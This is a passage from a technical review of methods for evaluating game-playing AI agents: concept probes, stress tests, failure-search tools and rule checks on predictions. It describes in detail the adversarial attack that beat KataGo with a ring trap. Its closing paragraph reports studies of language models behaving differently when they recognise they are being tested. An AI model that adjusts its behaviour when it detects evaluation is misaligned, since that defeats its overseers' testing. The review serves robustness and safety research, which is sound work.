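The researchers would then fit their probes, and choose the layer and any threshold, using familiar levels only. This cannot work if "key" and "red" always coincide, because the two probes would be identical. The levels would need something like the brackets' running difference, which varies in the familiar data and matters to only one of the rules. The researchers could draw objects of many colours and shapes in a border that the agent can never enter. The labels for "key-shaped" and "red" would then differ for these objects, while the reward stayed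 the same. The researchers would also need to check whether the agent represents scenery in the same way as its target.

Next, the researchers would write down a probability for every agent on every distinguishing level before anyone runs those levels. That would meet Lee and colleagues' demand that an interpretation be predictive. Li and colleagues kept some models out of the fitting, but they do not report registering their forecasts before testing behaviour. They also designed the task around two rules they already had in mind. Eighteen of their models followed neither rule, so a good study would also count how often agents do something no forecaster had listed.

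Finally, the forecasts from probes must beat forecasts made without looking inside the agent. One baseline should use only what each agent does on familiar levels, including its action probabilities, hesitations and rare mistakes. This baseline may be weak, because two goals can be impossible to tell apart from behaviour in training, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out. But agents with equal scores can still differ in small ways, and none of Li and colleagues' three predictors uses the models' answers to familiar inputs. Another baseline should use the training settings, which did better than internals in the bracket study's random selections. The same concern applies to *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026), which ranked 48 image classifiers by how similar their circuits stay across different styles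 of picture. The ranking correlated at 0.88 with accuracy on an unfamiliar style, against 0.58 for a standard comparison of activations. However, the classifiers also differed in architecture and training method, which might predict much of the ranking.

No published study appears to have carried out such a test on game-playing agents. *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miahi and colleagues, 2022) comes closest in using agents' internals. The researchers measured six properties of the activations, such as how sparse or varied they are, across more than 25,000 combinations of agent and task, and related them to performance when the goal in a maze moved. The representations that transferred best had medium values on several of these properties. But the agents learned the new task from reward, with their earlier layers frozen, so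 the results concern how useful a representation is for further learning. The properties are also not concepts that a person would recognise in a maze.

The closest work on forecasting is Brown and Young's maze study, which has the many agents such a test needs (298) but forecasts only from training history. On agents left out of the fitting, its forecasting model had an average error of 0.153, on a measure where perfect forecasts score 0 and treating every outcome as equally likely scores 0.368. Fitting a separate score for every object to each agent's own observed choices reduced the error to 0.092. The gap indicates how much probes could add, because it comes from stable preferences that the training history did not predict. A probe that could forecast some of these preferences from familiar mazes would give an evaluator new information.

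## Behavioural testing without looking inside the agent

An evaluator can also judge an agent by what it does in chosen situations, without examining its activations. Such a test covers the whole agent, including any search, and works on programs whose networks outsiders cannot inspect. However, it gives direct evidence only about the situations tested, so the test's value depends heavily on how the evaluator chooses them.

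### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails in a share *p* of situations, and an evaluator tests it in *n* of them, drawn independently. The probability of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

An agent that plays a hundred games without failing could still have a failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. After a thousand such games, the rate could still be up to 0.3 per cent.

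Even a low failure rate may be far too high when failures are costly. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To show with 95 per cent confidence that accidents happen less than once per 100 million miles, the company would have to drive about 300 million miles without one.

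Even a long series of tests without failures is evidence only about situations like those tested. An opponent who can steer the game towards a rare position that the agent plays badly may win far more often than opponents did in testing.

### Atari games made easier

One remedy is to change the test situations on purpose. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) did this for Atari games, following up the discovery that Pong agents watched the opponent's paddle. They built HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 variations on over 30 games. Each variation alters the game's memory while it runs.

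Most of the variations make a game easier or keep its difficulty about the same, because failure at a harder game might reflect only the added difficulty. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the cars stand still. In Kangaroo, the monkeys and falling coconuts are gone. In Pong, the opponent stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent. In Space Invaders, the player's shields shift sideways by one or three pixels, a change people often don't notice.

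The researchers tested ten types of agent on 17 games and about 30 variations. The agents had trained only on the original games. Six were deep networks that receive the screen image, and four used methods that pick out the objects on the screen, including the SCoBots with their readable decision trees. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an expert human scores 1, every type scored between 0.2 and 1.4 lower on the variations. The SCoBots' score fell the least. IMPALA, a deep agent with a more complex network, still beat the human expert on average.

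About 130 people each learned one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and a variation for another 15. They scored higher on the variation than on the original in 13 of the games. Their scores fell slightly on Bank Heist and clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed, though the deep agents' scores fell further. IMPALA lost more than half of its score on 10 of the 15 games, and the other deep agents generally lost more.

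The comparison somewhat favours people, who could keep learning during the last 15 minutes while the agents' parameters stayed fixed. The researchers also chose these 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them, so the gap would probably be smaller on randomly chosen variations. But drops this large on easier games are strong evidence that a high score on the original game does not establish robustness.

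Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts, but the scores alone cannot show this. A Pong agent that follows the opponent's paddle will fail when the paddle stops, but an agent that has never seen a parked car may just act erratically when it meets one. Koch and colleagues distinguish a misgeneralised goal from a loss of skill, and telling the two apart here would require recording what the agents did as well as how many points they earned.

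### Programs that search for failures

People had to think of each HackAtari variation, but a program can do part of that work. Uesato and colleagues showed this with a simulated racing car and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. The finished humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, too rarely for the researchers to learn from its falls alone, but earlier versions had fallen much more often during training. The researchers used records from those versions to train a network that predicts the risk of failure from the starting conditions. They then drew many random starts, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

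In the median case, the method found a fall by the humanoid after 33 episodes, while random testing took 110,000. For the car, it found a crash after 5 episodes, while random testing took 1,000. Across the tested agents, the median reduction in episodes was a factor of 3,100 for the humanoid and 198 for the car.

Testing mainly risky starts would exaggerate the failure rate, so Uesato and colleagues correct for it. If *f(x)* is the predicted risk of start *x*, they accept the start for testing with probability f(x)^α, where α is a number they choose. The estimated failure rate after *T* tests is

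Z · (1/T) Σₜ cₜ / f(xₜ)^α,

where cₜ is 1 if test *t* ended in failure and 0 otherwise, and Z is the average of f(x)^α over ordinary starts. A failure from a start with a 50 per cent chance of acceptance thus counts twice as much as one from a start that the method always accepts. To come within a factor of three of the humanoid's true failure rate 95 per cent of the time, the method needed 15,000 episodes, and random testing needed about 510,000.

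The method assumes that earlier versions of the agent fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. It also draws every starting condition from the ordinary range, so it finds rare failures under familiar conditions but doesn't test distribution shift.

A test can also mislead if nobody could have passed it. Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, address this with a tool called AIProbe, which, despite its name, does not look at activations. It works in three steps:

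1. It divides the range of each adjustable feature, such as the size of a grid or the number of lava tiles, into equal intervals and samples from every interval, so that the tests are spread across the whole range. It does the same for the agent's start and goal.
2. A separate planner tries sequences of actions in the simulator to find out whether the task has a solution.
3. The agent attempts the task. If it fails where the planner succeeded, AIProbe blames the agent. If the planner finds no solution, AIProbe blames the environment.

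To check the method, the researchers also tested agents they had deliberately damaged, for example by hiding part of the state from them. The table shows averages for each set of 10,000 tasks.

| Environment | Solvable tasks | Unsolvable tasks | Original agent's failures on solvable tasks | Failures with part of the state hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 9,975 | 25 | 263 | 120 |
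| Three agents sharing a space | 9,939 | 48 | 98 | 4,688 |
| Flappy Bird | 1,375 | 933 | 268 | 833 |
| Grid with lava | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 | 2,138 |

In the lava grid, the original agent failed 68 per cent of the tasks, but every task it failed was impossible. Without the planner to show this, an evaluator might have rejected an agent that completed every solvable task.

The aircraft results are more troubling because an agent that could not tell how far away the other aircraft was had fewer than half as many failures as the original. Mehta and colleagues found that the damaged agents flew faster and so avoided collisions. The paper's failure counts for this environment vary between tables, but the damaged agents always have fewer failures on AIProbe's tests. An evaluator who compared only those counts would have preferred an agent with an obvious defect, and that defect might matter a great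 deal in airspace where flying faster does not help.

AIProbe found more distinct failures than two rival tools in four of five environments. The researchers also asked the language model GPT-4o to write tests that the agents would probably fail. GPT-4o's aircraft tests produced about ten times as many failures as AIProbe's but covered only about an eightieth as much of the space of possible situations. The failures may therefore cluster in small regions that evenly spread tests mostly miss. The damaged aircraft agents failed more often than the original on GPT-4o's tests, but not on AIProbe's.

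AIProbe's planner is its main bottleneck. In Flappy Bird it ran out of time on about 7,700 of the 10,000 tasks, and it could not handle a walking robot whose simulator is slightly unpredictable. The tests for the three agents sharing a space covered fewer than one in a hundred million possible situations. A person also has to list the features that may vary, so AIProbe will never produce a blue key unless someone lists key colour.

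### How a weak Go player beat KataGo

An opponent that learns from experience can find a weakness that no person has listed. The best-known example comes from Go, where players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its *liberties*. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by self-play much as AlphaZero did. The researchers trained a second program, the *adversary*, only to beat KataGo. The adversary started from random parameters, played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers therefore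 had access to the network's output on any position, but the attack did not use its weights or activations. They began with older versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones, with more search, as the adversary improved.

The first adversary exploited the way a game of Go ends. A game ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules that KataGo used, doomed stones stay on the board and affect the score. The adversary left such stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed without capturing them. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the repaired version.

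They then trained a new adversary against the repaired version, using about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. With 4,096 search visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary still won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the original version and 95.7 per cent of 1,052 against the repaired one. More search helped, but with ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

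The adversary plays Go badly. A novice on the research team beat it, and on a public server it ranked at about the level of a beginner after more than 2,300 games. It beats KataGo by building a small group that looks dead and letting KataGo surround it with a ring of connected stones. The adversary then slowly encloses the ring from outside and captures it. In one analysed game, KataGo could have saved its ring at any time before move 189, with moves that a person with a few months' experience might find. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

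Other Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. Although the adversary loses to novices, it won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo without further training. A Go expert on the team learned the trap from the adversary's games and, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, and also beat Leela Zero. Other players have since used the trap against several more programs.

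KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals practised with it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. KataGo's creator, David Wu, estimates in a discussion of the online post *Go has been un-solved* that large rings in danger of capture occur naturally in fewer than 0.1 per cent of games.

### What KataGo's activations showed afterwards

Wang and colleagues learned of the weakness only after training the adversary, and they added an analysis of KataGo's activations to a later version of their paper. They compared pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, with the ring closed in one and open in the other. The score, liberties and best moves were the same or nearly the same, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

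In layer 26 of the network, two or three of the 256 channels changed across the whole board when the ring closed. Earlier layers showed no comparable change. Moving a stone did not produce this effect if the ring was already broken elsewhere. The same channels also stood out in a comparison of KataGo with a later version trained on ring positions.

This evidence links the failure to a particular place in the network, but it comes from three pairs of positions and one control. The researchers did not alter the channels to see whether KataGo's judgement changed. They also suspect that the problem starts earlier, because the retrained network begins to differ markedly from the original at about layer 21.

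Wu's explanation is that the network miscounts liberties around a ring. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a long group, it could pass a running total from stone to stone. For example, if a stone has one liberty of its own and three more lie to its east, the total passed to the west is four. This works for a line or a branching shape, but around a ring the total can return to its starting point, and the network may count the same liberties again. The group would then look much safer than it is. Small rings are common enough in training for the network to learn them separately.

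Wu was more than 70 per cent confident that this account is broadly right. The misjudgement disappears when the ring is broken but the inner group stays surrounded, which supports the account. Wu also ran Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program by hand on positions with intact rings, and all three badly misjudged them. An experiment with a different architecture has since made the part about convolutional networks less convincing.

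### Defences that stopped the old attack

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started about 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo with search. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.75 per cent on the adversary's chance of winning a game, but that bound applies only if the adversary does not adapt. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new KataGo, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

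Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in 2024. The first was KataGo's continued training on ring positions. The second alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The third replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of the board in a single layer. The researchers trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table shows the results, with two figures from the undefended program for comparison.

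| Defence | Attack | KataGo-style program's visits per move | Adversary's wins (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, 2022 network | original ring | 4,096 | 97 |
| None, 2022 network | original ring | 10,000,000 | 72 |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | new ring | 4,096 | 65 |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | new ring | 65,536 | 27 |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91 |
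| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring with a small inner group | 65,536 | 42 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | new long ring | 512 | 81 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | new long ring | 4,096 | 4 |
| Vision transformer | new ring | 65,536 | 78 |

*Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary, gives the figure of 27 per cent. KataGo is superhuman at 512 visits, while the vision transformer needs about 32,768 to match top human players, so its 78 per cent also reflects strong play.

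The defences made attacks harder. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, and the defended program nearly always beat the adversaries it had already met. But it did not learn to handle rings in general. The new rings differ in size, location and the stones inside them, yet people find them all about equally easy to handle. In a comment on the summary, Wu explains that ring fights, like ordinary fights, come in an enormous number of varieties, but self-play produces too few ring fights for a network to learn them well.

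The vision transformer also lost, so convolutional networks are not the sole cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, in which a program plays only against an opponent with the same blind spots. They also cite another group's hybrid of the two kinds of network, which was more robust on a set of ring positions but still vulnerable. These tests cover networks up to May 2024 and do not establish how later versions of KataGo would perform.

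The experiments also show that a failed attack is hard to interpret. Three of the programs from the middle rounds lost relatively few games to the adversaries trained against them. Tseng and colleagues doubt that these programs were more robust than the final one, because the final adversary beat all of them. They think the earlier adversaries got stuck during training. An adversary's win rate therefore sets a minimum on how vulnerable a program is, and a low rate may only mean that the search for weaknesses was poor.

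### Could a concept probe have found the weakness first?

At least one probing study had the opportunity to find this weakness. In April 2022, months before the attack, Tomlin and colleagues published their probes of ELF OpenGo, one of the programs that people later beat with the ring trap. They suggested that similar work might one day expose agents' weaknesses. However, their positions came from ordinary games, where dangerous rings are very rare. The four patterns they labelled by rule were cuts, eyes, ladders and walls, none of which depends on whether a group closes into a ring.

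If Wu is right, the concept to probe was the number of liberties of a large group. Testers had some reason to choose it, because Go programs were known to sometimes overlook captures of very large groups. But a probe for "this group has at most three liberties" would have given a falsely reassuring result. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), KataGo's original paper, lists the network's inputs, which already mark every stone whose group has one, two or three liberties. The probe could therefore recover the answer directly from the input and would be right even for rings.

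A probe for larger counts would also have scored well on ordinary positions, because vulnerable rings are too rare to affect its average accuracy much. The evaluator would have seen the problem only by scoring the probe separately for groups of different shapes and sizes. This is the most plausible way probing could have found the problem before the attack did, since an evaluator could have sorted groups by shape without suspecting rings in particular. Researchers could still try this on the public 2022 network to see whether the estimated liberties are too high for rings. A discussion of *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a 2023 study of Leela Zero, proposed a related search for the mechanism that counts liberties, but the attack was already known by then.

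Probing for "this group forms a ring" might have misled the evaluator. Tseng and colleagues say that Go programs fail to represent ring shapes, yet Wang and colleagues found channels that change when a ring closes. Both could be true if those channels carry an inflated estimate of the group's safety. A probe might then detect rings accurately from this error, and its high score would suggest that the network understands rings.

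In the "gift" attack, which exposed a different weakness, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then needs to capture one stone in return. Superko, a rule against repeating an earlier board position, forbids that capture. KataGo's inputs include which version of the rule applies and which moves it forbids, so the rule could be decoded perfectly with a probe. In the comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu reports that switching the rule in these positions did not change the network's predictions. That check needed only the network's outputs, and it also came after the adversary had found the weakness.

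## Probing and behavioural tests compared on the same agent

Lovering and colleagues used concept probes and behavioural tests on the same Hex agent, which allows a more direct comparison of the two methods than studies that used only one. The agent is a publicly available program, similar in design to AlphaZero, that plays on a 9 × 9 board. They examined 21 training checkpoints, although a table in the paper lists 20.

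In Hex, Black tries to connect the top and bottom edges of the board, and White tries to connect the left and right edges. The players take turns filling one cell, pieces stay where they are, and a draw is impossible. Black moves first and can always win by playing perfectly. As Black, the fully trained agent won 92.2 per cent of its games against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to this size, so it must have made at least one losing mistake in each of the other games.

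### Nine patterns for beginners

The nine concepts are patterns that experienced players teach to beginners. Seven are positive, meaning they help the player who has them. Of these seven, four connect pieces in the middle of the board, one connects a piece to an edge, and two occur in ladders, where one player keeps pushing towards an edge and the other keeps blocking.

The two negative concepts concern moves to avoid. A *dead cell* is an empty cell that cannot affect the result, whoever fills it. A *captured cell* effectively belongs to one player already, because if the opponent plays there, that player can reply with a move that makes the opponent's piece useless.

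Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards for each concept, using about 2,000 to fit the probes and 500 to test them. They made two versions of each concept. In the short-term version, the pattern already connects to the edges, so using it wins the game. In the long-term version, the pattern doesn't yet connect to the edges and helps only later. They fitted a linear probe to every layer and compared concepts by selectivity, which discounts what a probe can learn from scrambled boards.

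By the end of training, the probes could read both versions, though they read the short-term one slightly better. Short-term concepts were easiest to read in the final layers and long-term concepts in the middle layers. The researchers suggest that short-term concepts either feed directly into the choice of move or need more information from across the board, and therefore more layers. An evaluator who probed only the last layer would have underestimated how well the network represents the same pattern earlier in a game.

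### The bridge test, move by move

The simplest positive concept is the *bridge*, in which two black pieces are not adjacent but share two empty neighbouring cells. If White fills one of these cells, Black can fill the other to connect the pieces.

To turn this pattern into a test, the researchers build a board in four steps:

1. They place the bridge at a random position on an empty board.
2. They connect its two ends to the top and bottom edges with black pieces.
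3. They run white pieces from the left and right edges up to the bridge.
4. They add random pieces until the position could occur in a real game.

White then plays A and needs only B to complete a chain across the board. The agent, as Black, passes the test only by playing B, which completes its own chain and wins. If it plays anywhere else, White plays B and wins.

Lovering and colleagues made 100 such boards for each concept and repeated the tests with three random seeds. They forced the win because the agent gets the same reward for a slow win as for a quick one. In one position, Black could win immediately, but in most of 100 runs the search selected a move that only guaranteed a win on the next turn. In another, where White could not stop Black, the agent took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations.

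When the researchers left out the defender's connections to the edges, so that a wrong reply no longer lost the game, the agent passed the behavioural tests less often. When it failed, it was often taking a longer route to victory. An evaluator who took these cases as evidence that the agent did not understand the bridge would have been mistaken.

Dead and captured cells have no winning reply to look for, so the researchers had the agent play against itself from a board containing such a cell. The agent failed the test if it ever filled the cell.

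### Behaviour improved before probe accuracy

The final agent could use all seven positive concepts to win. Pass rates on the behavioural tests began to rise about halfway through training, first for the full agent with search and later for the policy alone. For most concepts, probe accuracy started to improve after the agent's behaviour did, and both levelled off near the end of training.

Lovering and colleagues infer that the search finds the winning replies first and the network then learns them by imitating the search. This is plausible for the bridge test, where the right reply ends the game, so a search that tries it gets the result from the rules of Hex, whatever the network represents. An evaluator who probed the agent halfway through training would have underestimated how well it could already play.

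The ladder patterns were an exception, as probes could detect them easily from early on. But selectivity for them was low, perhaps because ladders lie along the edges and have fewer possible arrangements.

The order of improvement depends partly on how the researchers measured it. They dated the first improvement to the checkpoint where a score had risen 5 per cent above its starting value. Pass rates and probe accuracies start from different values, so a 5 per cent rise may not mean the same for both. But another result suggests that behaviour improved first. The network receives the board as a list of cells, with no information about which cells touch. The researchers compared the numbers that the first layer assigns to each cell and found that the layer began to reflect the board's layout only after the agent had started to improve on the behavioural tests.

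At the end of training, the agent still made pointless moves in about 25 per cent of the negative-concept tests. Probes also detected these concepts less well than the positive ones, so the two methods agree. But training may have done little to teach the agent these concepts, because a wasted move does not affect the result when the game is already won. In an undecided position, a wasted move in effect gives the opponent an extra turn, which could decide the game. The 25 per cent figure does not separate these cases, but an evaluator with a perfect Hex program could do so by counting only the moves that turn a won position into a lost one.

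Lovering and colleagues acknowledge they did not show that the agent's failure to recognise a concept on a given board causes a mistake on that board. Their evidence is averaged over many boards, and the agent's probe scores, pass rates and playing strength all improve at roughly the same time during training.

A stronger test would score the probe and the agent's move on the same boards. Suppose the probe misses the pattern on 10 of 100 boards and the agent plays the wrong move on 10. If the errors were unrelated, they would coincide on about one board. If they coincided on eight, a probe error would be a useful warning of a wrong move. Even then, a crowded board might cause both errors, so to establish a cause, researchers would need to change the activations and see whether the move changed.

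The behavioural tests are also ambiguous. All seven positive concepts appear in positions where the agent must stop an opponent who is about to complete a chain, so an agent with that one general skill might pass without distinguishing the patterns. Pass rates differed somewhat between concepts, which Lovering and colleagues take as a sign that the specific pattern matters. The tests also cover a narrow range of situations, and under the 3/n bound, even a perfect record on 100 boards is consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%.

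### Checking an agent's predictions

An agent that plans ahead also predicts future positions, and evaluators can inspect these predictions separately from its activations and moves. *Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) checks the predictions against human-written rules, an approach adapted from CheckList, which tests language-processing systems with large numbers of sentences generated from templates.

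The agent plays Tug-of-War, a strategy game built on StarCraft II in which two players send troops along two lanes towards each other's bases. Before each 30-second wave, the players choose which buildings to buy, and each building produces one unit per wave. A player wins by destroying either enemy base. If all the bases survive 40 waves, the player with the weakest base loses.

This agent has to learn the effects of its actions, whereas AlphaZero's search uses the exact rules of chess. One learned component predicts the state of the game after the next wave. Another ranks the possible purchases so that the search can discard most of them, and a third estimates the chance of winning. The search looks two waves ahead and assumes that the opponent will choose the best reply.

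Lam and colleagues assume that this search procedure is sound, so any mistakes must come from the learned components. People can then check individual predictions without following the whole calculation. The assumption is slightly too strong, because a search that looks two waves ahead can miss a danger three waves away.

Evaluators can write three kinds of rule:

- A *static rule* applies to a single predicted state. For example, a player cannot have troops of a type that none of their buildings produces.
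- A *transition rule* compares a state with the predicted next state. For example, a base cannot regain health.
- A *symmetry rule* compares predictions for two related inputs. For example, swapping the top and bottom lanes should simply swap the prediction.

A symmetry rule can expose an error even when nobody knows the correct prediction, since it only requires two predictions to agree. The software runs each rule as a database query and highlights every violation in the search tree.

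The agent's developers tried the method on one game that the agent had lost, although it normally won 80 to 90 per cent of games against the opponents they used. Over 29 decisions, the search had predicted 103,520 transitions from one state to the next. The table shows how often these predictions broke each of five rules.

| Rule | Violations |
| --- | --- |
| The enemy's top base cannot regain health | 26,540 |
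| The agent's own top base cannot regain health | 2,403 |
| An enemy base cannot lose health if the agent has no troops to attack it | 6,311 |
| The agent cannot have "immortal" troops without a building for them | 663 |
| The agent cannot have "baneling" troops without a building for them | 2 |

In about a quarter of the predicted transitions, the enemy's top base regained health, which the game does not allow. The developers suspect that the agent makes more errors about immortals than about banelings because immortals cost more and it rarely buys them. An evaluator could therefore test whether the agent plays badly against an opponent who relies on immortals, but Lam and colleagues do not report such a test.

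They also do not show that the errors caused the defeat. The agent might make just as many errors in games that it wins, and the paper does not compare wins with losses. A wrong prediction need not change the agent's choice. If the agent overestimates the enemy base's health by the same amount after every possible purchase, the purchase it ranks highest may stay the same.

In a second study, seven graduate students who had taken a course in reinforcement learning wrote rules for the same agent. None knew the game beforehand. After a half-hour tutorial, they spent the rest of a two-hour session writing 126 rules. Of these, 98 followed from the game's rules, and 12 described things that are usually true, so a violation would deserve a closer look. The other 16, about one in eight, were wrong and could have flagged a correct prediction as an error.

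About two-thirds of the usable rules were original rather than adapted from examples. Some detected the agent predicting that it could still win after losing a base. One student wrote 41 usable rules but concentrated on whether a few quantities stayed within their limits, while another wrote only 13 but covered ten kinds of error. An evaluator would therefore probably benefit from having several people write rules.

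The method requires search states that people can read. This excludes agents such as MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that plans using internal states it has learned. In Hex or chess, transition rules would find no errors, because the search already applies the exact rules. Symmetry rules could still test the network's value estimates. Rotating a Hex board by half a turn, for instance, should not change who is winning. But a rotation rule would miss a weakness like KataGo's misjudgement of rings if the network made the same error in every orientation.

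### Four combinations of results

When an evaluator has both a probe result and a behavioural test for the same concept, there are four possible combinations.

| Concept | Test | What the evaluator may conclude | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decodable | Passed | The agent copes with situations like those tested. Whether it does so by using the concept remains open. | The bridge in the final Hex agent |
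| Decodable | Failed | The information is available, but the agent does not turn it into the expected action. The failure matters only if the expected action was really better. | Language models that encode an opponent's strategy but do not choose the best reply |
| Not decodable | Passed | The agent can manage these situations without a readable form of the concept. The search may supply what the network lacks, or the probe may be too simple. | Some patterns in the Hex agent partway through training |
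| Not decodable | Failed | The concept may be missing, and training on it is worth trying. The two results could also have separate causes. | To some extent, dead cells in Hex |

In every row, the behavioural test gives more direct evidence of performance. Losing a position the agent should win is no less serious when the probe is accurate, and a poor probe score for an agent that wins every tested position is at most a reason to test more widely.

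A probe is more useful than a behavioural test for deciding how to respond to a failure. Suppose an agent keeps walking past a coin. If a probe can decode the coin's location from the agent's activations, the problem probably lies in how the policy uses that information, and retraining the later layers might be enough. If even a flexible probe cannot decode it from any layer, retraining only the later layers is unlikely to help. A monitor that relies on the agent's own features would also miss the coin, as may have happened in CoinRun.

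Results are easiest to overinterpret when a probe detects a concept and the agent also passes the behavioural test for it, because the agent may have passed without using the concept. A Hex agent, for example, could represent the bridge but pass because its search found the winning move. To tell whether the agent relied on the representation or the search, an evaluator could remove the search, alter the representation, or do both, and then repeat the test. In the Hex study, the policy also learned to pass the tests without search, so search during play cannot be the only explanation. This does not show that the policy used the pattern the probe detected.

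### Costs and blind spots

The three methods need different kinds of access and fail in different ways.

| | Concept probe | Behavioural test | Rules for predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access needed | The network's activations | Permission to run the agent | Search states that people can read |
| Labelling | Many positions with and without the concept | A known good action for each situation | One rule, which software applies to every prediction |
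| Coverage | Listed concepts, in the network only | The whole agent, in chosen situations | Predictions in the search tree, including for moves never played |
| False alarms | A concept the agent does not need, or one the probe cannot read | A different action that is just as good | A wrong rule, or an error that does not affect the action |
| Missed failures | A concept the agent represents but does not use | A situation that nobody tested | An error that no rule describes |

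For the main Hex agent, extracting activations and fitting probes took 362 minutes on a graphics processor, while the behavioural tests took 110. The study used 25 times as many boards for each probe as for each behavioural test. Both computing times are short, and a program generated all the boards, so the larger burden was probably the human effort of defining the patterns and designing the tests.

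Labelling effort can differ more outside such controlled settings. A probe requires someone to label whether a concept is present, while a behavioural test requires someone to decide what the agent should do about it, which can be much harder. A bridge in the middle of an open Hex board is easy to recognise, but the best move may be elsewhere. Lovering and colleagues' tests avoid this difficulty by using positions where the wrong move loses at once, so they provide little evidence about how the agent uses a bridge earlier in the game. Their probes cover those earlier positions, but only to test what the network represents.

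Rules about an agent's predictions can cover situations that the agent never reaches. Tug-of-War's developers obtained more than 100,000 predictions from one game in which the agent made only 29 decisions. Many of those predictions concerned purchases the agent considered and rejected. A behavioural test would have recorded only the purchases it made, though only those affected the game.

False alarms matter more when real weaknesses are rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 agents in 100 have a weakness connected with a certain concept. If a probe fails to find the concept in 8 of those 10 and in 18 of the other 90, it flags 26 agents, of which only 8, or about 31 per cent, have the weakness. An evaluator should therefore run a behavioural test before rejecting an agent for a missing concept. The test would take little effort if the evaluator can build situations that depend on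 the concept.

A missed weakness is harder to correct than a false alarm, because an evaluator who sees a reassuring result has no reason to keep looking. Using both probing and behavioural tests helps only if they miss different weaknesses, and a rare pattern, such as the rings of stones that KataGo misjudges, may be absent from both the positions used for probing and the test games.

Behavioural tests also assume that an agent acts during a test as it would in use, and this assumption is less secure for language models. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that, in its pre-release testing, several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model that recognises a test may behave well because it is being evaluated, or badly because its actions in a simulation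 have no real consequences. In a tentative experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), adding one line about a behavioural benchmark to the prompt cut a model's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what it measured did. Probes may help here, since *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models it studied. Board-game agents have not posed this problem, because they normally receive only the position and the rules, and their training gives them no reason to play differently when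 someone is evaluating them. An artificial test position may still be unfamiliar to them, but that is ordinary distribution shift.
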